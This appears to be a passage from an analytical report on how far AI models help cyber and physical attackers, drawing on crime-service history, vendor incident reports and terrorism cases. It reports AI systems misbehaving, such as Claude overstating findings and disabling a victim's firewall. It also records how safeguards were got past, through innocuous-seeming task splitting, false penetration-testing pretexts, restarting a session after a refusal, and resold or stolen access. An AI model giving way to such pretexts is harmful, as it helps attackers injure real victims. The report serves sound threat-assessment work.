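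Crime services also depended on much dull work. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and found that they spent most of their time on maintenance. They rented and configured servers, moved to new hosting companies when the old ones banned them, and helped customers who couldn't work the website. Few competent people were willing to manage the servers, and when one of them left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Boredom led to burnout, which caused some services to close.

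AI agents may be good at much of this work. If so, AI could make crime services cheaper and more reliable, and the customers might never use a model themselves. Trials that give a model to a novice wouldn't detect this effect.

### More attackers, more harm?

Booters almost certainly increased the number of attackers, since they let people with no technical skill launch this kind of attack. But the average attack probably became less serious, because someone trying to win a video game wants to do much less damage than someone trying to silence a political opponent.

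Exploit kits mainly let each attacker reach more victims. A kit attacked every visitor automatically, and Blackhole may have infected 9% to 14% of them, according to screenshots that Grier and colleagues cite as anecdotal evidence. Even if each victim lost little, the total loss could be large.

According to Collier and colleagues, small specialised groups were still behind the rarer and more harmful attacks. Ransomware only partly fits this pattern, because its developers could equip many separate groups of intruders for serious attacks. But to succeed, those intruders usually need to know how to move through an organisation's network, or to work with someone who does. Ransomware services combined the skills of capable people and did less for complete beginners.

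The skills buyers still needed were often not technical. Collier and colleagues point out that buyers had to find an honest seller among many swindlers, afford the kit, get it working and then cash out. These tasks require money, contacts and persistence, and an operator might bring similar general competence to an AI model.

Thomas and colleagues call payment a "unique bottleneck". In one study they cite, just three banks handled the payments for 95% of the web addresses advertised in spam. Complaints to the card networks from the owners of counterfeited brands disrupted criminals' payments for months at a time. Criminals could replace a server quickly, but finding another bank was much harder. Cryptocurrency later let ransomware criminals collect payments without a bank that would accept them as customers, though they still had to exchange the cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

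### AI on underground forums

If AI were already turning unskilled people into capable cybercriminals, some of them would probably discuss it on underground forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of this in a collection of forum posts kept by the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre.

The University of Strathclyde announced that the researchers had analysed 100 million posts, but that is roughly the size of the whole collection. CoinGeek reports that they examined 97,895 threads from after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and analysed 3,203 of them closely, which is still a large sample.

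Until the end of 2025, people on the forums mostly used AI to produce code they would otherwise have copied, check for errors and look up commands. Most of those who benefited could already program. People with little skill got less from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it, than from ready-made scripts. Hughes and colleagues say that vibe coding became widespread on the forums in 2026 but still worked well only for skilled people.

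AI was most successful at hiding patterns that security staff look for and at running social media bots for harassment and fraud, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. Sophos, a security company, saw a lack of skill on the forums it examined, where sellers offered access to models such as ChatGPT and Claude but people were asking each other how to set them up.

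This is evidence against a large effect on unskilled criminals up to 2025. It is less informative about the most capable groups, who have little reason to describe their methods on a forum that researchers can read. The finding about 2026 is probably based on only a few months of posts, since the paper appeared in March. RAND's retest, in which agents solved attack challenges with almost no human help, used models released around that time, so the forum results may already be out of date.

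Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may come through the job market. If AI or a weak economy leads companies to lay off programmers, some of those programmers may turn to crime and bring skills that the forums lack. Cybercrime could then become more capable even if AI never made beginners any better at it. The forum data don't test this prediction.

### Where the comparison breaks down

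A kit contained a fixed set of exploits, and a visitor with up-to-date software was safe from most of them. Kit authors added exploits for newly disclosed flaws very quickly, as iTnews' *#BlackHat* (2012) reported, but software companies could fix those flaws too. Models are more worrying in this respect because they can help with problems that nobody prepared them for, such as an unfamiliar network or an unexpected error halfway through an attack. They can also keep looking for new flaws after companies fix the ones they have found.

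But a kit's customer didn't have to ask good questions or check the answers, so the step the kit performed had almost no handover loss. This may be why less skilled people on the forums preferred ready-made scripts to AI. Agents are closer to kits in this respect than chatbots are. Skilled people can also use models to write better kits and sell them to people who couldn't get useful work out of a model on their own.

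Police could arrest the people who wrote exploit kits. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also cut off individual users, and unlike Blackhole's author, it has good reason to turn criminals away. The resale of access that Sophos found makes it harder to keep them out. Neither the company nor the police can take back downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

Zeus, a program that criminals used to steal from bank accounts, is a closer precedent for open-weight models than Blackhole. Its sellers charged several thousand dollars a copy until someone leaked the source code. Imitations soon appeared, and nobody had to pay for the program. But Collier and colleagues report that users then paid a monthly fee for someone to configure and maintain it. Many people still couldn't use the program without help. A capable agent might now provide that help, so a free model could remove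 more of the need for skill than free software did.

The history of crime services supports the claim that people can combine different skills without ever meeting. Someone who could run a fraud but couldn't write an exploit could rent one, just as a capable operator might use a model to supply missing expertise. The same history is evidence against the idea that selling the most technical step is enough to turn someone with no other skills into a serious attacker. Booters gave such people a complete attack, but a fairly limited one.

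These criminals wanted money, and the barrier they found hardest to get around was cashing out. That barrier would not stop someone who wants to shut down a hospital or spread a disease, because they have nothing to cash out. But such a person would find fewer ready-made services, because most sellers built theirs for people who wanted to make a profit.

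## Cyber operations in which people used AI

Since late 2025, AI developers and security companies have described many real attacks in which people used language models. The attackers chose their own goals and had real victims, which no trial can reproduce. Investigators can often tell from the records what the person and the model each supplied, but rarely what the person could have done without the model.

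### Ten minutes to approve an attack

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

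Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. People chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the review.

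If the longer tasks also had the longer reviews, people account for only about 3% to 5% of the time in these two examples. But time is a poor measure of how much the campaign depended on them, because a reviewer who spots a false result in ten minutes may save days of wasted work. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

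Before the attacks began, people had also built a system that split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and had connected Claude to existing security-testing tools. They told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing defences. Anthropic's estimate, which was based on the speed and volume of requests, would miss most of this preparation.

The group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without Claude. Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it relied mostly on publicly available tools. Claude probably helped mainly by letting a few people attack many organisations at once. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns, but this campaign can't show that because professionals ran it.

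### From state spies to a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operators with a wider range of skill. The table compares four of its cases. The last column is a judgment based on what Anthropic reports about each operator.

| Operator | What people supplied | What Claude supplied | Likely result without Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies (GTG-20006) | Targets, methods and changes to the AI agents' instructions | Phishing systems, repairs to malware, sorting of stolen data | Similar espionage, but slower |
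| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft gang (GTG-50014) | Goals, ways in, sale of data and extortion | Understanding of unfamiliar systems, bulk extraction of data | Some of the same thefts, from fewer victims |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two students (GTG-10007) | Research direction, a test laboratory, some hands-on intrusion | Continuous search for software flaws, attack code | Unclear, because members had relevant training |
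| One French-speaking activist (GTG-50029) | Targets, stolen access to Claude, publication of data | Help with attack code, reconnaissance and a search site | Probably a smaller campaign |

AI mainly made the spies faster. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage group, and found that they targeted more than 20 organisations. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. People still chose each target. A group like this already had the skills it needed, but automation reduced the time defenders gained by detecting its tools.

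The ShinyHunters case is closer to one in which the model supplies expertise that the people lack. The criminals often gave Claude only a general goal and, according to Anthropic, may not have understood the systems they were stealing from. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. People tricked employees into giving them access and ran the extortion, since they still had to turn a break-in into money, as in the older trade in crime services.

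CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) describes the Chinese-speaking operation as the work of two undergraduates, but Anthropic itself says only that two of the operators were undergraduates, who were studying computing and communications. One of them had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. One of the group's automated workflows identified more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. The two students were early in their careers but not novices, so the case suggests that a model can make up for a lack of experience more than for a lack of training.

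The activist worked alone against European political parties, media organisations and the companies that provided their software. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. Claude helped develop an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw and worked on at least four websites. The activist also built a site where people could search by name for individuals linked to a political movement. The site combined newly stolen data with tens of millions of records from older breaches.

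Anthropic presents this as AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced attackers. That may be right, but Anthropic doesn't report what this person could do before using Claude. If the activist was already a good programmer, the model may have supplied months of labour and very little skill. The uplift would be real either way, but if it was mostly labour, unskilled people would be no more dangerous than before.

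Anthropic's cases suggest that one person with some skill can now do work that used to take a team. They give less support to Anthropic's stronger conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic also reports that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the amount of work an attacker hands to a model is not a good guide to the harm.

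### How dangerous were 832 banned accounts?

Anthropic chose those cases because they were new or notable, so they don't show what most attackers do with a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

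Most of these people wanted help with preparation. About 67% used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), which many serious attacks require, though some of the others may have moved laterally without Claude.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. It adds together three parts:

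- The threat posed by the person, including their technical skill.
- The model's contribution to the harm they asked for.
- The harm that occurred or could have occurred.

The score is the sum of three parts because multiplying them would give zero whenever one was missing. Someone who means harm and builds working malware with Claude, but has no known victim, would then appear to pose no risk. If the parts counted equally and this person had full marks for the first two, adding them would give a score of 67, although no attack had taken place.

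A score like this helps defenders decide which accounts to look at first. Guru and colleagues state that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A high-scoring account can still belong to someone who can't get past one step of the attack.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half contained roughly 400 accounts, that rise is too large to be due to chance. But the activity changed much less. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, and the largest change Guru and colleagues report for any technique is a 12% fall in the development of new tools. If many accounts scored just below the threshold for medium risk, a small shift could have pushed a lot of them over it.

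Detection may also have improved, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. If Anthropic became better at recognising when someone was using Claude inside a victim's network, it would catch more high-risk accounts and see more of what they did, even if attackers behaved as before. Guru and colleagues think attackers' behaviour did change, because more people with low or middling skill were asking for help with live operations. Anthropic could test this by applying the same detection methods to stored records from both halves of the year.

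To see how much skill mattered, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and correlated it with the remainder. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the remainder. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), which carries Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

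Neither figure measures success, so this doesn't mean that unskilled people broke into networks nearly as often as skilled ones. The way accounts entered the sample could also have weakened the correlation. An unskilled person whose requests looked harmless would probably not have been included, so the unskilled people in the sample are those who seemed dangerous for some other reason. The most skilled people may have avoided detection or used downloaded models. It is also hard to judge someone's skill from a record in which the model does much of the work.

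GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues think it scored higher because the group had built a system that let Claude carry out many steps in sequence. So the group's most important contribution was engineering that a list of attack techniques doesn't include. Attackers can now download similar systems, which makes this skill less scarce than it was in 2025.

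### Over 600 devices and a record of failures

AI developers can see what people ask for, but they often can't see whether an attack worked. Amazon had a better view of one attacker, who had left plans, tools and notes on an unprotected server. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries.

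The attackers supplied a motive, ordinary hacking tools and enough knowledge to run them. At least two commercial AI services supplied plans, commands and a large collection of scripts. The victims had left login pages open to the internet and used weak passwords, so the attackers needed no new software flaw to get in. In several organisations, they then took the complete database of user credentials.

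Their notes also show that they repeatedly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. The models gave technically accurate commands, but the attackers couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan or work out why an attack had failed. They moved on when they met good defences. This handover loss in a real crime is consistent with the RAND trial's results on the harder attack chains.

AWS thinks a campaign this large would previously have needed a bigger and more skilled team. That seems plausible, although criminals could automate password guessing long before language models existed, so they could have broken into some of those 600 devices without AI.

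A model can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success by letting them attack more targets, even if they become no better at breaking into any one of them. Suppose someone has a 4% chance against each target and can attack 5 a month alone or 50 with a model. The chance of at least one success in a month rises from 18% to 87%. If clumsy use of the model halved the chance against each target, the monthly chance would still be 64%. Attacking more targets doesn't help someone who wants to get into one particular well-defended organisation.

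In another case from Anthropic's September report, a Russian-speaking criminal took a method that had worked against one AI company and tried similar attacks on about 30 in four days. The same person also tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

### When the model supplies the judgment

People sometimes delegate judgment to the AI. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes research by Gambit Security on a suspected ransomware operator who broke into six organisations in June 2026. After gaining access to one of them, the operator asked Claude which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and picked out the live production database and the store of client documents. The operator might have found these without help, but probably more slowly.

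Claude also made serious mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, it changed the settings of a firewall, which then became unreachable. That could disrupt the utility's work but also alert it to the attack. In another break-in, Claude refused to continue because it had no confirmation that the operator was allowed to be there. The operator got around the refusal by opening a new session and claiming to have permission.

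Another attacker combined models from two companies. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026) reports the security company Check Point's findings on one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude produced and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and suggested what to attack next, and those suggestions went back to Claude. The attacker reached about 400 million records, far more than one person could have read. It is unclear what this person could have done alone, but the second model evidently did the work of analysts that a lone criminal wouldn't normally have.

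### Attacks without an approval step

Google's reports over 2026 describe people giving AI more of the work. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains, such as faster target research and malware writing. By September, Google had investigated an attacker who used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to plan and carry out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The AI agents found and fixed problems on their own. Even so, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google as saying that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets.

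Two months later it had seen something close to one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found a server on which AI agents studied newly released software fixes to identify the flaws they corrected, then wrote attacks and launched them without a person approving each one. A year earlier, GTG-1002 had kept a person in that approval role. Someone still had to build the system and buy or steal access to the models, and the victims suggest that this person had an interest in French websites. The server also held stolen data, but that doesn't show how many of the automatic attacks worked.

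Many AI-written attacks don't work. After software makers fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of non-working attack programs appeared online. Google also says the new automated tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An experienced operator may therefore still help by deciding when to go slowly.

The FBI issued a warning in November about ARTEX, a free program that lets a language model run several stages of an attack. According to a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), it lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once. Microsoft linked a similar program, CyberStrikeAI, to a break-in at an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The attacker planted backdoors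 on three servers within 13 minutes. That time shows how fast the software can work, but it is very weak evidence of how skilled the attacker was.

Such programs still need a capable model, and Google names the cost of access as one of the main barriers for attackers. Many attackers now steal access, and criminal shops resell it. In the worst cases Google investigated, the owners of hijacked accounts faced charges of up to $1 million. The lone activist in Anthropic's case used stolen keys for a month.

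### More reports, or more attacks?

In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) introduced a public list of reported attacks in which people used AI or probably did. By 17 November 2026, the list, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), had 289 entries, including frauds that used cloned voices and faces.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
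| Incidents in which AI carried out part of the attack | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |

In 197 of the 289 cases, AI only assisted a person. It worked semi-autonomously in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The share of cases in which AI carried out part of the attack rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, which fits what Google and Anthropic describe.

The list includes only incidents that companies or journalists published, as stated in its introduction. Companies have become more interested in AI misuse and better at finding it. A case in which an agent did most of the work is also more likely to make the news than one in which a chatbot corrected a phishing email. Both would push these numbers up. About 70% of the incidents were each reported by only one independent publisher, so outsiders can't easily check them. The list also misses attacks that nobody noticed, including some by people careful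 enough to run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Counts of attacks don't show which attackers used AI. Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown software flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. AI may have contributed to the increase, but August could also have been an unusual month.

The companies that publish these cases also benefit from them, because a developer can show that it catches criminals and a security company can show customers why they need protection. These incentives make it likely that impressive attacks are published more often than dull failures. They don't make the accounts false, and Amazon and Anthropic both report failures by attackers and models. A company that bans thousands of accounts could correct for this bias by choosing a hundred at random and reporting how far each person got.

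A control group would be harder to find. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now probably uses AI in some way and has benefited from it. If he is right, few attackers could serve as a comparison. Investigators who have followed a criminal group for years could instead compare its break-ins per month, and the kinds of network it could get into, before and after it started using AI. They would have to allow for changes in the group's membership and in its victims' defences, and for the chance that they missed more of its earlier attacks.

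## Attempts at physical attack: which skills were missing

A model can now do most of the work of attacking a computer network, but a physical attack still needs people to get materials, make a working weapon and use it. Some groups attempted physical attacks long before chatbots existed, and their failures suggest what a model would have had to supply.

### A rich cult that failed at biology

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader wanted to hasten the end of the world. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a doctor. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone.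 Several members accidentally breathed in the supposed anthrax and reported no ill effects.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the cult's biological and chemical weapons programmes, draws on insiders' accounts. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks practice explains much of the difference between the two programmes. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had trained in virology and, in Bleek's view, lacked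 the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria.

The cult had other problems besides lack of practice. It probably never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Two members said they knew their anthrax was a harmless type and planned to make it lethal, which was almost certainly beyond them. The cult released its supposed botulinum toxin even though mice exposed to it had stayed healthy. The leader changed the programme's direction on a whim. In late 1990 the cult feared a police raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't return to biology until 1992. It also avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared being traced.

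The cult lacked knowledge, practice, good management and judgment. It's hard to say which mattered most, because Bleek thinks other obstacles would have stopped the cult even if it had overcome the first ones.

A current model could have explained what the mouse test meant, but the cult had little need for AI to understand it. A model might also have made things worse by building on a bad plan, as Mythos Preview sometimes did in the trial described earlier.

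Aum is good evidence that money and science degrees don't make a capable operator. It is weaker evidence about how a patient, well-run group that lacks one piece of expertise would do, because Aum was neither patient nor well run. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, warns that future groups may be less inept.

### One person with the right training

In 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist who had worked with anthrax for many years, had sent the letters and acted alone.

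Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011, a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared it without anyone noticing.

If the FBI was right, one trained person did what a cult with thousands of members could not. But Ivins also had a laboratory and access to dangerous material through his job, so we can't tell from his case how much was due to skill and how much to access. If the FBI had the wrong man, someone skilled must still have made the potent product in the letters. Either way, the letters suggest that the most dangerous operator may be an expert who gains little from a model.

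### Why governments struggled too

Even governments with large budgets and trained scientists have often been disappointed by their biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article about state and terrorist programmes, Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this mainly to how people worked together. Success depended on management, the organisation of the work and a social environment in which knowledge could spread. Secrecy made this harder because it limited who could talk to whom. She found the same constraints in South Africa's small programme and in Aum.

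Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) later developed the argument in a book of the same name, where she found that such programmes rarely met expectations, however much governments spent. She titled her chapter on the American programme "Scientific Progress, Operational Failure" and her chapter on the Soviet one "Failed Integration".

These governments wanted reliable military weapons, a higher standard than a terrorist might set, so a programme that disappointed its generals could still have produced something terrible. But she points to the skill of getting a group of people to share what they learn, which is easy to overlook in a list of attack steps. A model can't make rival scientists cooperate or stop a leader from changing the plan every few months.

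Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. Her argument is less convincing now than in 2024, because models have become better at operating tools and correcting their own errors, as in the robot test described earlier. A model may also let one person do work that once needed several, leaving fewer people to organise and fewer who might reveal the plan.

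### Weapons engineers who used Claude

Besides the cyber cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report covers six cases of conventional weapons work: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to design weapons or write software for weapons. Anthropic says these people already had expertise in the hardware and access to it.

The Yemeni group went furthest towards a physical result. It was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, and it used Claude in place of human software engineers. Members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

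An engineer could have written this software, though a search engine could not, so the uplift depends on how easily the group could have found an engineer. That may have been difficult for a small cell in northern Yemen, so this is the case in which the model is most likely to have supplied a skill the people lacked. Banning the group did not remove the simulation tools it had already built, which worked without Claude.

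The other groups probably had more alternatives. A freelance team in Russia, with ties to a regional university, worked on a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. One Chinese user produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes, and had Claude review each draft as a hostile critic. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences and later set its default scenario in Taiwan.

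In the last two cases, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to look for ways around European trade controls, and a Chinese editor used it to compile briefings on foreign weapons. Neither used it to develop a weapon. Clerks and analysts normally do this kind of work. Claude probably helped most of these users more by saving them time than by letting them do something they couldn't have done without it.

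### Scientists whose aims nobody knows

Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. All five cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm.

In the first case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked Claude from helping with a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Researchers planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a service that gave scientists covert access to Claude in countries where it isn't offered, and later sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*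 (2026).

In the second case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because of safeguards on the stronger models, the researcher could use only two weak ones, and Anthropic judged that the help these gave with study design and data analysis was mostly clerical. In the third, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. Their stated aims were largely medical, though one researcher asked Claude to describe some substances vaguely in progress reports.

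These were not attacks, but they show how trained people divide the work with a model. The scientists supplied the laboratories and the practical skill, and used the model for planning, analysis and writing. Much of the underlying knowledge was presumably in the scientific literature, but the model is better compared with a capable assistant than with the internet. Such an assistant might have needed weeks to write what Opus 5 wrote in an hour.

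Anthropic deliberately let most work on venoms and toxins through its biology filter, because it built the filter mainly to stop novices from making known biological weapons. If trained people gain more from models than novices do, as some of the expert trials suggest, such a filter misses an important part of the risk. But blocking all of this work would also stop a lot of useful medicine. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science.

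### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Police and court records now include several violent attacks in which the attacker had used a chatbot. But an attacker who used a chatbot depended on it only if the attack would probably have failed, or never taken place, without it.

The third column of this table is a judgment, since nobody can rerun these attacks without the chatbot.

| Attack | What the attacker asked about | Would the internet have served? | Outcome |
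|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives, ammunition and the law | Probably | The attacker died and nobody else did |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | Guns, past shootings and busy times on campus | Yes | Two people died |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Probably | The attacker died and four people were injured |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Reportedly, how to build weapons | Unclear | A mass shooting at a school |

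The Las Vegas attacker was a decorated special forces soldier who had served twice in Afghanistan (Fortune, 2025). He shot himself just before his vehicle exploded outside a hotel. MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* quotes the local sheriff as saying this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. According to Police1, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet, along with warnings. This reply served OpenAI's interests, but it was probably accurate. The attacker's army background also helped him more than a few answers from a chatbot did.

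A man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, but they also charged another man with sending him materials. Those materials would have been harder to get elsewhere than the information from the chatbot.

The Florida case has the fullest record. Prosecutors accuse a 20-year-old student of the shooting, and he has pleaded not guilty. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) found that he asked ChatGPT eight questions about firearms and 11 about mass shootings in the three hours before the attack. He also asked when the student union was busiest. He could have learned the same things from a gun manual and a few visits to the building, and one of the shooter's two guns still failed.

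His chat history raises a different concern, that a chatbot could make someone more willing to kill. That would increase the danger even without any uplift, and none of the trials in biology or cyberattack would detect it. In the previous year he had messaged ChatGPT more than 6,600 times, often about loneliness, suicide and extremist violence. ChatGPT suggested crisis lines but kept the conversation going. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports that on the morning of the attack he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, and ChatGPT described the likely media coverage. The chat logs can't establish whether ChatGPT made him more willing to kill, and OpenAI denies responsibility for the attack.

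The Canadian case may involve more technical help. OpenAI had closed the 18-year-old attacker's account over conversations about gun violence but decided not to tell the police, although some employees urged it to. A later Mother Jones investigation, relayed in Armed with Reason's newsletter *GVPanorama* (2026), found that ChatGPT had helped the attacker build 3D-printed weapons. It's unclear whether the attacker used those weapons at the school. If so, and if the attacker could not have built them from other people's instructions, this would be the first of these four attacks to depend on a model.

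### Mechanics, riders and a chatbot

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria, is a better example of people and a model supplying different skills. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports her finding that both main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactics and secrecy, and to review missions afterwards. ADF Magazine adds that the factions had specialised units and internal training for using AI.

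In one account, from Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*, fighters on motorcycles kept dying in the trenches around military bases. A commander who had seen a motorcycle jump in a film asked a chatbot how his men could get across. The chatbot gave advice, mechanics adapted the motorcycles, and the riders practised until they stopped falling in. They then captured a base.

The model supplied the smallest part of this. The idea came from a film, and the group already had mechanics, riders, weapons and the authority to make people practise. Videos and forums about motorcycles would probably have worked as well, although a chatbot that answers spoken questions may be easier than a search engine for someone who reads little. Other fighters may have had more to gain from AI, such as those who needed help with unfamiliar weapons.

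Former members could also be wrong about how much AI helped, as the programmers in METR's trial were. But Juelich had studied the group for almost a decade and reached people whom studies of online posts would miss. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) notes that her latest interviews took place in mid-2025, so they concern models that are now old.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin are more sceptical. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), they argue that AI makes terrorists' research and propaganda more efficient, but that there is little evidence that it gives them new abilities. Terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and reliable methods. They say a chatbot can also offer a "false affordance", seeming to make something possible when it doesn't. They add that unconventional weapons would still take great skill,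 and that al-Qaeda invested heavily in them without ever showing a serious capability.

They also cite Thomas Hegghammer, who studies jihadism and observed that jihadists didn't seem to be using generative AI. Juelich's interviews contradict this, at least for Boko Haram. But her findings mostly fit the rest of their argument, since the group used AI to get better at the kinds of attack it was already carrying out.

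### How little the missing cases prove

Very few cases are on record, and researchers count them differently. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases of operational use of AI by July 2026, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) found that plotters used AI to learn, to picture an attack and to refine their plans.

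A rise in these numbers is hard to interpret, because chatbots have become so common that attackers would use them more even if the chatbots didn't help. Researchers could compare the plots with similar ones in which nobody used AI, and check how far each got before it failed or police stopped it. With eleven cases, this comparison could detect only a very large effect.

Nobody has publicly linked a biological attack with mass casualties to an AI model. This is only weak evidence that models haven't raised the risk, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI. Suppose the chance of one was 1% a year and models doubled it to 2%. The chance of seeing no attack in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would fall only from 96% to 92%. If models had raised the risk tenfold, to 10% a year, the chance would still be 66%. The evidence is weaker still for models that could plausibly help an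 expert, which have existed for much less than four years.

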